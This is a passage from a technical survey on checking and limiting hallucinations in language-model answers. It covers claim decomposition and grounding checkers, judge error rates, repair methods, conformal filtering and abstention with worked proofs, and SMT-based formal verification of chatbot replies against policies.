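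Even a faithful split can make checking less accurate. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had annotators mark the sentences in news articles that bore on each part. Splitting clearly improved a model's verdicts on whole rumours when each part came with its own evidence, but it did not help, and often made the verdicts worse, when the same block of evidence was repeated after every part. A developer who splits claims should therefore also run a separate search for each part.

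Akhter and colleagues also found that when verdicts on the parts were unreliable, a cautious "unverified" harmed the final verdict less than a confident mistake. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains the splitter with a reward that depends partly on how well the judge then performs. This made the checks more accurate, but the developer must be able to train the splitter.

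### Missing evidence and wrong sources

A checker can miss evidence because it reads only part of a document. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, after inserting false passages into half of the answers. The detector that could read 32,000 tokens had a recall (the share of errors caught) of 0.55. The other could read only 8,000 tokens, so it had to cut off most documents, and its recall was 0.06. It seldom raised an alarm when the relevant passage was missing, so a developer watching only the number of alarms could have thought the answers were fine.

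Search engines cause a similar problem by returning short snippets. SAFE reads only these snippets, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page. Fan and colleagues built a checker that opens the full page or PDF. On roughly 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether the source supported the content, compared with 82% for SAFE. Two human annotators agreed 93% of the time.

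A wrong source is harder to notice because every later step can work correctly. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer by Lexis+ AI that applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from the *Casey* decision, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. That answer would have passed a check against the text of *Casey*.

Official references can be incomplete too. Afane and colleagues scored the tools' answers against a list that US Department of Labor attorneys had spent months compiling. They then checked the apparent errors of STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and found that the list had missed many real provisions, such as self-employment programmes, or laws authorising them, in five states. Correcting the list raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. They did not recheck the errors of the two commercial products, so those products may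 also be more accurate than reported.

### Errors by the judge

The passage about Afonso mentions Urraca, so a judge that relies too much on matching names might accept her as his mother. Judges also make the opposite mistake and reject claims that the source supports.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured both kinds of error on answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. Their judge, an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.88. They flagged every claim to which it gave less than a 50% probability of support:

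| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1,035 | 171 |
| Supported claims | 1,549 | 4,166 |

Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the share of unsupported claims from 17% to 4%, but it would also remove 27% of the supported ones. Three out of five flags were wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% would help only a little. Slightly more than half of the flags would still be wrong, and 254 unsupported claims would be missed instead of 171.

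In a typical deployment, an even larger share of the flags would probably be wrong, because Mulakkayala and colleagues ran the judge only on answers that another detector had already flagged, where errors were common. If 5% of claims were unsupported and the judge's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only one flag in seven would be right.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Once the judge has flagged a claim, deleting it is the safest repair but can discard something true. One answer in the same study contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed the prison term too, while rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" kept it.

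Mulakkayala and colleagues applied three kinds of repair to 916 answers. The first deleted flagged claims, the second replaced them with similar text from the source if there was a suitable passage, and the third had a model rewrite them. Before accepting a replacement or rewrite, the software checked it for new names, dates and numbers missing from the source and ran the judge again. If the new text failed, the software used a simpler repair. Other language models then checked the repaired answers for unsupported content.

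| Repair | Claims kept | Answers with unsupported content, Qwen judge | Answers with unsupported content, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Delete | 62% | 54% | 65% |
| Replace with source text | 72% | 62% | 69% |
| Rewrite | 79% | 65% | 71% |

The ranking of the repairs is more reliable than the percentages, because both judges also flagged unsupported content in about three quarters of the answers that annotators had marked as clean. The pipeline edited 84% of the answers marked as clean. Some edits may have fixed errors the annotators missed, but others probably damaged good answers.

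Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful. Replacement once turned a remark about a restaurant's ambience into a complaint about its menu, and the software counted the claim as kept. A team that judges repairs only by how many unsupported claims remain will favour deletion, even if it leaves too little information for the answers to be useful.

### Small checkers and large judges

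Three kinds of model commonly serve as the judge. An entailment model, such as the NLI classifier used in SelfCheckGPT, scores whether a passage supports a claim. A span detector reads the source and the whole answer and marks the unsupported words, so the answer doesn't have to be split into claims first. A prompted language model is given the source and a claim and asked whether the source supports the claim, which requires no special training.

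*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares all three at Microsoft, along with a simpler method that looks for names and other entities missing from the source. It reports F1 scores, which balance missed errors against false alarms, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Judge | F1, Microsoft's summaries | F1, public SummaC data | Time per check |
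|---|---|---|---|
| Missing entities | 44 | 70 | Not reported |
| Entailment model | 56 | 78 | 1.2 s |
| Span detector | 64 | 80 | 1.3 s |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | 63 | 81 | 7.9 s |

The span detector roughly matched GPT-4 in a sixth of the time. It learned from examples that GPT-4 had labelled, so a large model can label the training data once and a small one can then do the routine checking. Newer detectors are much faster. Liu and colleagues' 32,000-token detector took about 11 milliseconds for an 8,000-token input when it processed several at once, and 63 milliseconds for 24,000 tokens.

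In March 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that lightweight entailment models matched or beat language models at scoring claims in biographies, while using over 100 times less computation. Their best small model, a version of DeBERTa with 184 million parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. But their estimates for a single pass over 2,000 tokens show only about a 29-fold difference in computation. Elsewhere in the study, they averaged five responses per claim from the language model, which would raise the difference to almost 150-fold and may explain the reported figure of over 100.

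Larger language models were not reliably better judges either, since performance rose with size among the Llama models but fell among the Qwen3 models. Asking the judge for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging several responses helped. Asking it to reason step by step did not reliably improve its performance.

These comparisons used open-weight judges and supplied the relevant Wikipedia page, so they do not show that DeBERTa can replace a current flagship model. Small entailment models are probably less accurate when a claim depends on a calculation or on several widely separated passages. A sensible design would run a small checker on every claim and send only those with middling scores to a larger judge.

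### Chain-of-verification

A model can also check its own draft without consulting a source. Researchers at Meta introduced one such method, chain-of-verification, in 2023. The model writes a draft, then writes questions that would test it, such as "Who was Afonso II's mother?" It answers each question separately and, in the best-performing versions, without seeing the draft. It then revises the draft wherever the answers conflict with it.

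Hiding the draft matters because models tend to repeat mistakes they can see. In the conversations Fan and colleagues studied, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers.

Chain-of-verification can help when the model has learned a fact but misstated it in a longer text. A short, direct question may then produce the correct answer, "Dulce of Barcelona". If the model has learned that the mother was Urraca, its answer to the direct question will repeat the error and seem to confirm the draft. If the model has never learned the fact, the two answers may differ, which is a useful warning but doesn't show which answer, if either, is right.

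Wang and colleagues at Emory University and Amazon used a model's confidence to decide when it needs outside evidence. Their system uses the score that combines true-or-false probabilities with contradictions between explanations. If both parts of the score are favourable, the model judges the claim from memory. Otherwise the system searches for evidence, most thoroughly when both parts are unfavourable. With GPT-4o on claims that combine several facts, the system identified false claims with an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for SAFE. It also writes better-targeted search queries than SAFE, so not all of the gain comes from self-checking. The system needs grey-box access.

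### A production system at Microsoft

In an early analysis, only 5% of the errors that could be checked against the source involved a new name or other entity, so name matching was not enough. The team at Microsoft combined its three small detectors into one score and put the system into production. When the score is high, the system either blocks the text or sends it to GPT-4 for rewriting.

Over one month, detection took a median of 1.2 seconds and flagged 3.2% of outputs. Rewriting cut the share that still had to be blocked to 0.58%. Few outputs needed rewriting, so it added nothing to the median time, but at the 98th percentile it added 4.7 seconds to the 2.4 seconds for detection.

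In a separate test on 630 bullet points from summaries, the system flagged 25. A human reviewer agreed with 15 of the flags and found that rewriting had fixed 10 of those 15 errors. With only 25 flags, the 95% interval for the share of correct flags runs from 41% to 77%. When GPT-4 reviewed flags on live traffic, it agreed with more than 80% of them. That figure is probably too high, because the detectors had learned from GPT-4's labels and may share its mistakes. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft do not report how many errors the system missed among the other 605 bullet points.

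### Grounding checks from cloud providers

Teams can use a cloud service instead of building their own checker. In 2025, Google Cloud offered a grounding check that took an answer and a set of passages, returned a support score between 0 and 1, and linked each supported claim to the passages behind it. Amazon Bedrock scored how well the source supported the answer and how well the answer addressed the question, and it blocked answers that fell below the customer's minimum for either score. Microsoft's Azure service marked unsupported text and could propose a correction.

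All three compared the answer only with text the customer supplied. As with any scorer, a buyer still has to test them on labelled answers from the intended application.

### Source collections and missing guarantees

Checking against sources suits organisations that already maintain a collection they trust, such as a hospital's guidelines or a company's product manuals. Someone has to remove outdated documents and fill gaps, because the checker can't detect either. Source quality is much less certain with an open web search. The Decoder reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources in the Google results that Oumi analysed.

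Neither RAG nor a checker puts a statistical bound on how many released claims are false. The 4% of unsupported claims that would have remained in the test by Mulakkayala and colleagues is only a benchmark result. Search failures also add to the judge's errors. If the search finds the decisive passage for 90% of false claims and the judge catches 86% of those, the checker catches only 77% of false claims, assuming that it lets claims through when evidence is missing. A designer can get a bound by setting the judge's threshold with conformal prediction.

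## Conformal filtering and abstention

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to choose a score threshold that bounds the error rate. The calculation takes a few lines of code and can use scores based on text alone, so it is the most direct way to put a statistical guarantee on a proprietary model. (With access to the weights, a designer can also use scores computed from internal activations.)

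The threshold can determine which claims to delete from an answer, when to withhold a whole answer, or which of several candidate answers to show. The theorem's guarantee is different in each case.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, filter an answer claim by claim:

1. Collect $n$ questions like those the system will receive and have the model answer them. Split each answer into claims and label every claim true or false.
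2. Give each claim a score that is higher the more likely the claim is to be true.
3. For each answer $i$, record $R_i$, the highest score among its false claims. If it has none, set $R_i=-\infty$.
4. Choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ and compute $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ recorded values.
5. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above $\hat q$ and merge them back into a text.

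The filtered answer then contains a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$. A single false claim makes the whole answer count as an error, so the bound is demanding for long answers.

### Proof of the bound

Let $R_{n+1}$ be the highest score among the false claims in the new answer. This value is unknown because the new answer is unlabelled, but the proof uses only its rank. At least one false claim survives the filter exactly when $R_{n+1}>\hat q$.

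Now sort all $n+1$ values from smallest to largest. If the calibration answers and the new answer are exchangeable, $R_{n+1}$ is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ places. It is no larger than $\hat q$ exactly when it lands in one of the first $k$. Therefore

$$P(\text{no false claim survives})=P(R_{n+1}\le\hat q)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge\frac{(n+1)(1-\alpha)}{n+1}=1-\alpha.$$

Ties between values can only raise this probability, because the filter also deletes claims that score exactly $\hat q$. Without ties, the probability exceeds $1-\alpha$ by less than $1/(n+1)$.

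The bound holds for any model and any scorer. Even random scores would satisfy it, but the filter would then have to delete many true claims along with the false ones. If the calibration set is too small, $k$ is larger than $n$, no threshold is safe, and the filter has to delete everything. A 10% error rate therefore requires at least 9 labelled answers, and a 1% error rate requires at least 99.

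### An example with 19 calibration answers

Suppose a designer has labelled 19 answers and tolerates an error rate of 10%. Each claim's score is the share of 20 repeated answers that support it, and each labelled answer's value is the highest score among its false claims. The threshold is the $k$th smallest of these values, where $k=20\times 0.9=18$. Four of the answers contain no false claims, so they rank lowest. The other 15 have values from 0.05 to 0.70 in steps of 0.05, plus one of 0.85. The threshold is therefore 0.70.

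The model now answers a new question about Afonso II:

| Claim | Score | True? | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| He became king of Portugal in 1211. | 0.95 | Yes | Keeps |
| He was the son of Sancho I. | 0.90 | Yes | Keeps |
| He married Urraca of Castile. | 0.65 | Yes | Deletes |
| He was the son of Urraca of Castile. | 0.60 | No | Deletes |

The filter removes the false claim but also removes a true one. If the model had named the wrong mother in all 20 repeated answers, the false claim would have scored 1 and the filter would have kept it. The bound allows such failures in up to one answer in ten.

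The bound holds only on average over calibration sets, so some sets produce thresholds with error rates well above it. With 19 answers per set, about one set in twelve would produce a threshold with a true error rate above 20%. This happens less often with larger calibration sets.

### Results on GPT-4 answers

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4, which also split its answers into claims and merged those that passed the filter. They used 50 requests for biographies, 50 Google search queries and 50 competition mathematics problems. They labelled every claim themselves, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. To score a claim, they sampled five more answers and had GPT-4 count how many contained it.

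The filter raised the share of biographies free of false claims from about a quarter to about 80% while keeping about half of the claims. On the search queries, it achieved a gain of about 15 percentage points by removing a quarter of the claims. A similar gain in mathematics required removing only a tenth. The filtered biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy kept his newspaper career and his teaching but omitted his date of birth and his supposed award nominations.

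They also split each set of 50 answers in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. On average, the share of error-free answers closely matched the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation is due to chance, because each test half had only 25 answers.

The bound applies only to errors as the labels define them. Mohri and Hashimoto, for instance, counted subjective statements as correct, so their guarantee doesn't rule out dubious opinions. The guarantee also covers the merged text only if merging neither adds nor drops a claim. Showing users the surviving claims as a list would avoid this assumption.

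A looser version of the method guarantees only that a chosen share of the kept claims, such as 90%, is true. Mohri and Hashimoto found that this version kept few additional claims.

### Withholding whole answers

When the answer is a single name or date, the system can only release it or abstain. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, release an answer if its score is at least $\lambda$. Let $W(\lambda)$ be the number of calibration questions on which the system would release a wrong answer at that threshold. The designer picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

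$$\frac{W(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

Adding 1 counts the new question as if the system had answered it wrongly. With 99 calibration questions and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold may let through at most four wrong answers.

This rule bounds wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the answers given. A system that answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 of them wrong satisfies a 5% bound, even though a quarter of its answers are wrong.

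The proof requires that a stricter threshold never increase the quantity being bounded. The number of wrong answers released meets this condition because a stricter threshold can only remove some, but the error rate among released answers may rise if the threshold withholds mostly right answers. A designer who needs a bound on that rate can list candidate thresholds in advance and compute a confidence limit for each. This takes more labelled answers because the designer has to divide the permitted chance of failure among the thresholds.

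Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their rule with Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. Some of the questions asked when a person could have visited a place, given a list of what that person was doing at other times. One score counted how many of ten further answers matched the original, as judged by Gemini itself, and another was the answer's log-probability. With 3,200 calibration questions and a tolerance of 10%, the results were:

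| Score | Answer rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 89% | 6.5% | 7% |
| Log-probability | 78% | 8.4% | 11% |

Both scores met the 10% bound, but counting matches let the system answer more questions and make fewer errors. With log-probabilities, more than 10% of the answers given were wrong, which the bound permits. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well. A program graded the answers, and manual checks on 100 timetable questions suggested that the true error rates could be up to 5 percentage points higher.

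Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tried rules whose bound holds for 95% of calibration sets instead of on average. With large calibration sets, the best of these rules did almost as well as the average-case rule. But their results for very small sets don't fit the method they describe. With ten calibration questions and a tolerance of 10%, one rule gave wrong answers to 12% of the test questions. Ten questions are too few for such a bound, since the true error rate could be as high as 26% even if the system got none of them wrong. A correct version of the rule would have abstained every time. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 calibration questions, even if the system gives no wrong answers to them.

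### Returning several candidate answers

Some systems can show the user more than one answer. Such a system samples several candidates per question, scores each and returns all those above a threshold. To set the threshold, the designer records the highest score among the correct candidates for each calibration question, then takes the $k$-th largest of these values. By the same ranking argument as before, the returned set contains at least one correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

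For the question about Afonso's mother, the set might be Urraca and Dulce. This set meets the guarantee, but the user still has to work out which name is right. Answer sets are therefore more useful to a librarian who can look up two names than to a customer who wants one reply. The set also can't contain an answer the model never produced, so a 90% target can't be met if the samples for more than a tenth of the questions include no right answer.

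Answer sets can be larger than necessary. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) drew five answers from Llama 3 8B to each of a set of school mathematics problems and scored them with a separate model. To include a right answer 95% of the time, the standard threshold kept 4.7 of the five candidates on average. Keeping only the best-scoring candidate gave a right answer 96% of the time. The scores ranked answers to the same problem well, but one cut-off for all problems made poor use of that ranking. Before adopting answer sets, a designer should check whether the top candidate alone meets the target.

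### A consistency threshold for security planning

Conformal abstention can also apply to actions. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) have a model plan the response to a cyberattack, with actions such as disconnecting a server infected with ransomware. They count an action as hallucinated if it doesn't reduce the expected remaining recovery time. An example is patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

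At each step the model proposes $N$ actions and predicts the remaining time $T_i$ after each one. The consistency of the proposals is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T_i-\bar T)^2\Big),$$

where $\bar T$ is the average prediction and $\beta$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. If the consistency is above a threshold, the system picks the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains, tests the action in a simulated copy of the network or asks an expert, adds the result to the prompt and tries again.

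Hammar and colleagues used three proposals, $\beta=0.9$ and a consistency threshold of 0.9. Predictions of 5, 5 and 5 remaining steps have a consistency of 1, while 5, 5 and 6 have a consistency of 0.82. So if the predictions are whole numbers, the system acts only when all three are the same.

The threshold comes from $n = 100$ cases in which the action the system would have picked was hallucinated. It is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\kappa)\rceil$-th smallest consistency among these cases, so a new hallucinated action passes with probability at most $\kappa$, here 5%.

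The calibration set contains only hallucinations, so the bound doesn't cover how often good actions pass. If 300 of 1,000 proposed actions are hallucinated, at most 15 of the 300 pass on average. If 350 of the 700 good actions also pass, about 4% of the executed actions are hallucinated. If only 35 good actions pass, that share rises to 30%. The bound also applies to each attempt separately, but the system keeps trying until something passes. If it makes three independent hallucinated proposals in a row, the chance that at least one passes is up to 14%. Proposals written after feedback may also differ from those in the calibration set, which would break the proof's assumption that all cases come from the same distribution.

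In tests on 25 recorded incidents, removing abstention raised the average rate of hallucinated actions from 2% to 6%. The full system needed 12 actions per recovery on average, compared with 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that difference also reflects the feedback and planning steps. Hammar and colleagues used a fine-tuned open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, but the threshold requires only the proposed actions and predicted times, so it would also work with a proprietary model.

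### Uneven error rates across topics

An average bound can hide large differences between groups of questions. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) filtered texts on eight topics by the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B, aiming for 80% of answers without a false claim. The table gives the share they achieved on five of the topics with three ways of setting the threshold:

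| Topic | One threshold for all | One threshold per topic | Threshold adapted to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Inventions | 86% | 79% | 80% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Events | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Artworks | 65% | 80% | 81% |

With a single threshold, more than a third of the texts about artworks still contained a false claim, although the overall average met the target.

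Setting a separate threshold for each topic gives each topic its own proven bound, but the designer must know the topic of every new question and label a calibration set for each topic. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a more flexible method in 2024 that trains the scorer and sets thresholds for groups defined in advance. In tests by Rubashevskii and colleagues, their method exceeded the target on all eight topics, reaching 81% to 83% with Gemma, and tended to delete more claims.

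Rubashevskii and colleagues' own method needs no topic labels. A small neural network reads an embedding of the prompt and predicts how strict the threshold should be. The method divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, then calibrates one threshold on the rescaled scores. The overall bound holds however bad the predictions are, as long as the network is trained on different examples from those used for calibration, so the designer needs two labelled sets. The evenness across topics was observed in tests, but no theorem guarantees it. Results also varied more between random splits of the data than when all prompts shared a single threshold. The experiment used 2,400 texts per model, with GPT-4o labelling the claims.

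Adapting the threshold evened out the error rates but did not preserve many more claims. With either a single or an adapted threshold, the filter deleted between 79% and 89% of Gemma's claims on every topic. At the same target, it had deleted only about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies. Gemma's weak scorer probably explains much of the difference.

Ye and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee a chosen error rate for each individual question without further assumptions. The same question rarely appears twice, so the calibration set contains almost no information about the error rate on that exact question. Ye and colleagues therefore aim for guarantees over features of the question. If one feature marks medical questions, for example, the bound holds on average over medical questions. The designer has to choose the features in advance, and groups that the features can't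 express get no guarantee.

On the school mathematics problems, Ye and colleagues used a measure of difficulty as the feature. In the fifth of the problems where coverage was worst, a single threshold produced sets that included a right answer only 80% of the time. Thresholds that depended on difficulty raised this to 89%, short of the 95% target. One variant then shortened the sets from 4.7 candidates to 2.4 by cutting each set off after its best-scoring member. The theorem doesn't cover that cut, and on trivia questions the shortened sets contained a right answer only 76% of the time, against a target of 80%.

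### Empty answers

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success in the proof. Suppose a filter meets a 90% target on 1,000 answers by emptying 500 and leaving a false claim in 100 of the rest. Then 20% of the non-empty answers contain a false claim.

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how much useful content filtering leaves when a model answers from a supplied source. They used three kinds of task:

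- biographies of 601 people, with each person's Wikipedia page as the source
- about 1,000 competition mathematics problems, with background notes written by GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model
- 1,000 Google search questions, each with a passage containing the answer

The study measured the share of error-free answers, how many answers kept at least one claim, and whether the surviving claims were enough to answer the question. At strict targets, the filter left many answers empty and kept few of the true claims with every scorer used, even though the model always had the right source.

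Better scores can reduce the loss of true claims. On the mathematics problems, letting the scorer read the source preserved more true claims at every target and left fewer answers empty at strict targets. But a filter can only delete claims, so it can't add information the user needs if the original answer lacks it. Designers should report the share of empty answers alongside the guaranteed error rate and tell the user when the system has withheld the whole answer.

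### Broken chains of reasoning

Filtering claims separately can leave gaps in an argument. In the standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the step "$p^2$ is even" follows from the earlier step "$p^2=2q^2$". A filter might give the earlier step a low score and delete it, but keep the later one. Every remaining claim would be true, but the reader couldn't see why $p^2$ is even.

Coherent filtering (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025) addresses this problem. A language model first draws a graph of which steps depend on which. If the filter deletes a step, it also deletes every step that depends on it. In calibration, a step counts as correct only if it is true and follows from the steps before it, so the bound covers the reasoning as well as the individual facts.

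The designer needs a dependency graph for every answer and labellers who can judge whether one step follows from another. As Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, the proof also assumes that adding correct steps never makes a valid deduction invalid. This is reasonable in mathematics but less so for arguments with exceptions. For instance, "The contract is binding" may follow from the signatures until someone adds that one signatory was a minor.

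*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that existing versions of coherent filtering remove up to 60% of true claims when the tolerated error rate is below 10%. These versions score a step by how often it reappears when the model answers the same problem again. In one example, all 12 steps of a solution were correct, but it used Vieta's formulas, an approach the model seldom chose again. Key steps therefore scored 0, and the filter deleted the whole solution.

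### Training the scorer to keep more claims

To save more of these steps, Hittesdorf and colleagues train the scorer for the filter it will serve. A hard threshold gives a training algorithm nothing to work with, because a tiny change in a score usually changes nothing and occasionally flips a decision. They replace the threshold $\tau$ with a smooth curve. A step with risk score $r$ then survives to the degree

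$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau-r)/T}},$$

which approaches a strict yes or no as $T$ shrinks. They smooth the choice of threshold and the deletion of dependent steps in similar ways. Training then simulates calibration and filtering over and over, and adjusts the scorer to keep as many true steps as possible. After training, the designer goes back to the ordinary filter with its hard threshold. The bound still holds if the designer calibrates the threshold on answers that played no part in training.

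The trained scorer is a weighted sum of up to 30 features, including how often a step reappears, its position in the solution and how many other steps it connects to. It kept nine of the 12 steps in the Vieta problem. On 202 mathematics problems averaging 7.3 steps, with a target of 97% error-free answers, it kept an average of 1.8 steps per problem, compared with 0.7 for the untrained scorer. It still removed about three-quarters of the steps. The share of error-free answers was within half a percentage point of the target.

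On a second data set of 710 problems, many of them simpler, the trained scorer met nine of ten targets and kept more than the untrained one at six of those. Training did not help at the strictest targets. At 98% and 99% on the mathematics problems, the filter deleted every step because there were too few labelled errors to find a safe threshold.

With a scorer trained in the usual way, to classify steps as correct or incorrect, the filter kept almost nothing at strict targets. The threshold depends on the highest-scoring errors, so a few false steps scored with high confidence raise it even if the classifier is right about most steps. Training the scorer through the filter penalises those errors. This requires another labelled set in addition to the one for calibration, and for coherent filtering the labels must also cover the dependency graphs.

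### New questions, new models and planted errors

All these bounds depend on the calibration examples resembling the new cases. Chen and colleagues broke this assumption deliberately in two experiments.

One test filtered answers from Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, using thresholds calibrated on 50 labelled GPT-4 answers per task. The share of error-free answers sometimes fell below the target, especially when the target was strict and most clearly in mathematics. With some scorers that compare claims with the source, the filter met the target but kept far fewer true claims. This pattern changed with other models.

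In the other experiment, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote these distractors to resemble plausible model errors. As the share of distractors grew, the share of error-free answers fell sharply below the target. The distractors were designed to be convincing, so the experiment is a stress test and does not show how often a deployed filter will fail.

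Chen and colleagues also added distractors to the calibration set. When distractors made up a quarter of the claims in the test answers but only a tenth of those in the calibration set, the filter still missed its target by a wide margin. Matching the proportions let the filter meet its target but left many more answers empty. A designer who prepares for planted errors this way has to guess how common they will be and accept losing more content.

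Gibbs and Candès proposed a different remedy for gradual change in 2021, which adjusts the threshold as results come in. Let $e_t$ be 1 if answer $t$ turned out to contain a false claim and 0 if it did not. The system replaces the fixed tolerance $\alpha$ with a working value that it updates after each answer:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-e_t).$$

With a target error rate of 10% and a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, each error lowers the working tolerance by 0.009 and each clean answer raises it by 0.001. If the tolerance falls below zero, the system withholds everything until the tolerance recovers. Adding up the updates shows that the average error rate over $T$ answers exceeds the target by at most $(\alpha_1+\eta)/(\eta T)$, where $\alpha_1$ is the starting tolerance. With a starting tolerance of 10%, the average over the first 1,100 answers is at most 11%. The bound does not assume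 exchangeability.

This works only if each answer is checked soon after it is given. That is realistic for a forecast or code with tests, but expensive for a medical summary that an expert has to read. The bound also covers only the average over time, so errors can cluster just after a sudden change. Hittesdorf and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out how to extend this kind of adjustment to answers whose steps depend on one another.

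A weighted method does not need constant feedback. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new questions, an approach that Rubashevskii and colleagues attribute to a 2026 paper by Lin and colleagues. For example, if tax questions become twice as common, each tax question in the calibration set should count about twice as much relative to the others. The usual guarantee for weighted conformal prediction is exact only if the weights are right, and in practice the designer has to estimate them. The threshold is also less stable when it depends on a few heavily weighted examples.

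Weighting can't help with a kind of question missing from the calibration set. It also can't correct for a provider's update that changes the model's answers to the same questions. In both cases the designer has to label new answers and calibrate again.

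## Checking answers with formal rules and proofs

Checks based on formal logic need no calibration set, so unlike conformal bounds, they don't fail just because users start asking new kinds of questions. Someone writes the relevant rules in a formal language. A language model then translates each answer into the same language, and a solver or proof checker determines whether the answer follows from the rules. The result is exact for the translated statement, but the translation can be wrong.

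### A leave rule and four answers

Suppose a company has this policy: "Full-time employees with at least two years of service get 20 days of leave a year. Everyone else gets 15." With three variables, for full-time status, months of service and days of leave, the policy becomes two rules:

$$(\text{isFullTime}\wedge \text{tenureMonths}\ge 24)\rightarrow \text{leaveDays}=20$$

$$\neg(\text{isFullTime}\wedge \text{tenureMonths}\ge 24)\rightarrow \text{leaveDays}=15$$

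Suppose an employee asks how much leave she gets, and a chatbot replies, "You have been here for 30 months, so you get 20 days." A language model splits this reply into a premise $P$, tenureMonths = 30, and a conclusion $C$, leaveDays = 20. An SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist, then checks the reply against the rules $M$. The conclusion follows from the rules and the premise exactly when $M\wedge P\wedge\neg C$ has no solution.

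Here the solver finds a solution, a part-time employee with 30 months of service who gets 15 days. It also finds a full-time employee for whom the reply is right. The reply is therefore neither proved nor refuted, and the two cases show which condition is missing. The table gives the verdicts for this reply and three others, using the verdict names from Amazon's system.

| Answer | Verdict | Reason |
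|---|---|---|
| "You have been here for 30 months, so you get 20 days." | Satisfiable | True only for full-time employees |
| "You work full time and have been here for 30 months, so you get 20 days." | Valid | No counterexample exists |
| "You work full time and have been here for 12 months, so you get 20 days." | Invalid | The rules give 15 days |
| "Your allowance is 18 days, so you must work part time." | Impossible | Nobody gets 18 days |

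The solver has to test for impossible premises first. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the last answer would otherwise count as valid.

A person could check these replies by eye, but solvers are more useful when many conditions interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives an example with park admission fees. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted that answer. The solver found that she can visit, because buying $15 of park credit for $9 changes the discount and brings the total, with tax, to $35.34.

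### Errors in translation

A mistake can enter when someone translates the policy into rules or when a model translates an answer. If both leave rules had "> 24" in place of "≥ 24", the solver would produce a valid proof from those rules that a full-time employee with exactly two years of service gets 15 days, which is false under the actual policy.

Translation can also drop part of an answer. If the chatbot promises "20 days of paid leave" and no variable records whether leave is paid, the solver checks only the number of days. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns customers about this with the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The claim may pass if the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine.

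Some mistranslations don't change the verdict. If the model writes 36 months where the chatbot wrote 30, the full-time employee's answer is still valid, so a test that compares only verdicts would miss the error. Singh and colleagues trained a verifier to catch such cases (*LEANGUARD*, 2026). A trained verifier can also make mistakes, so it lowers the risk but doesn't extend the logical guarantee to the translation.

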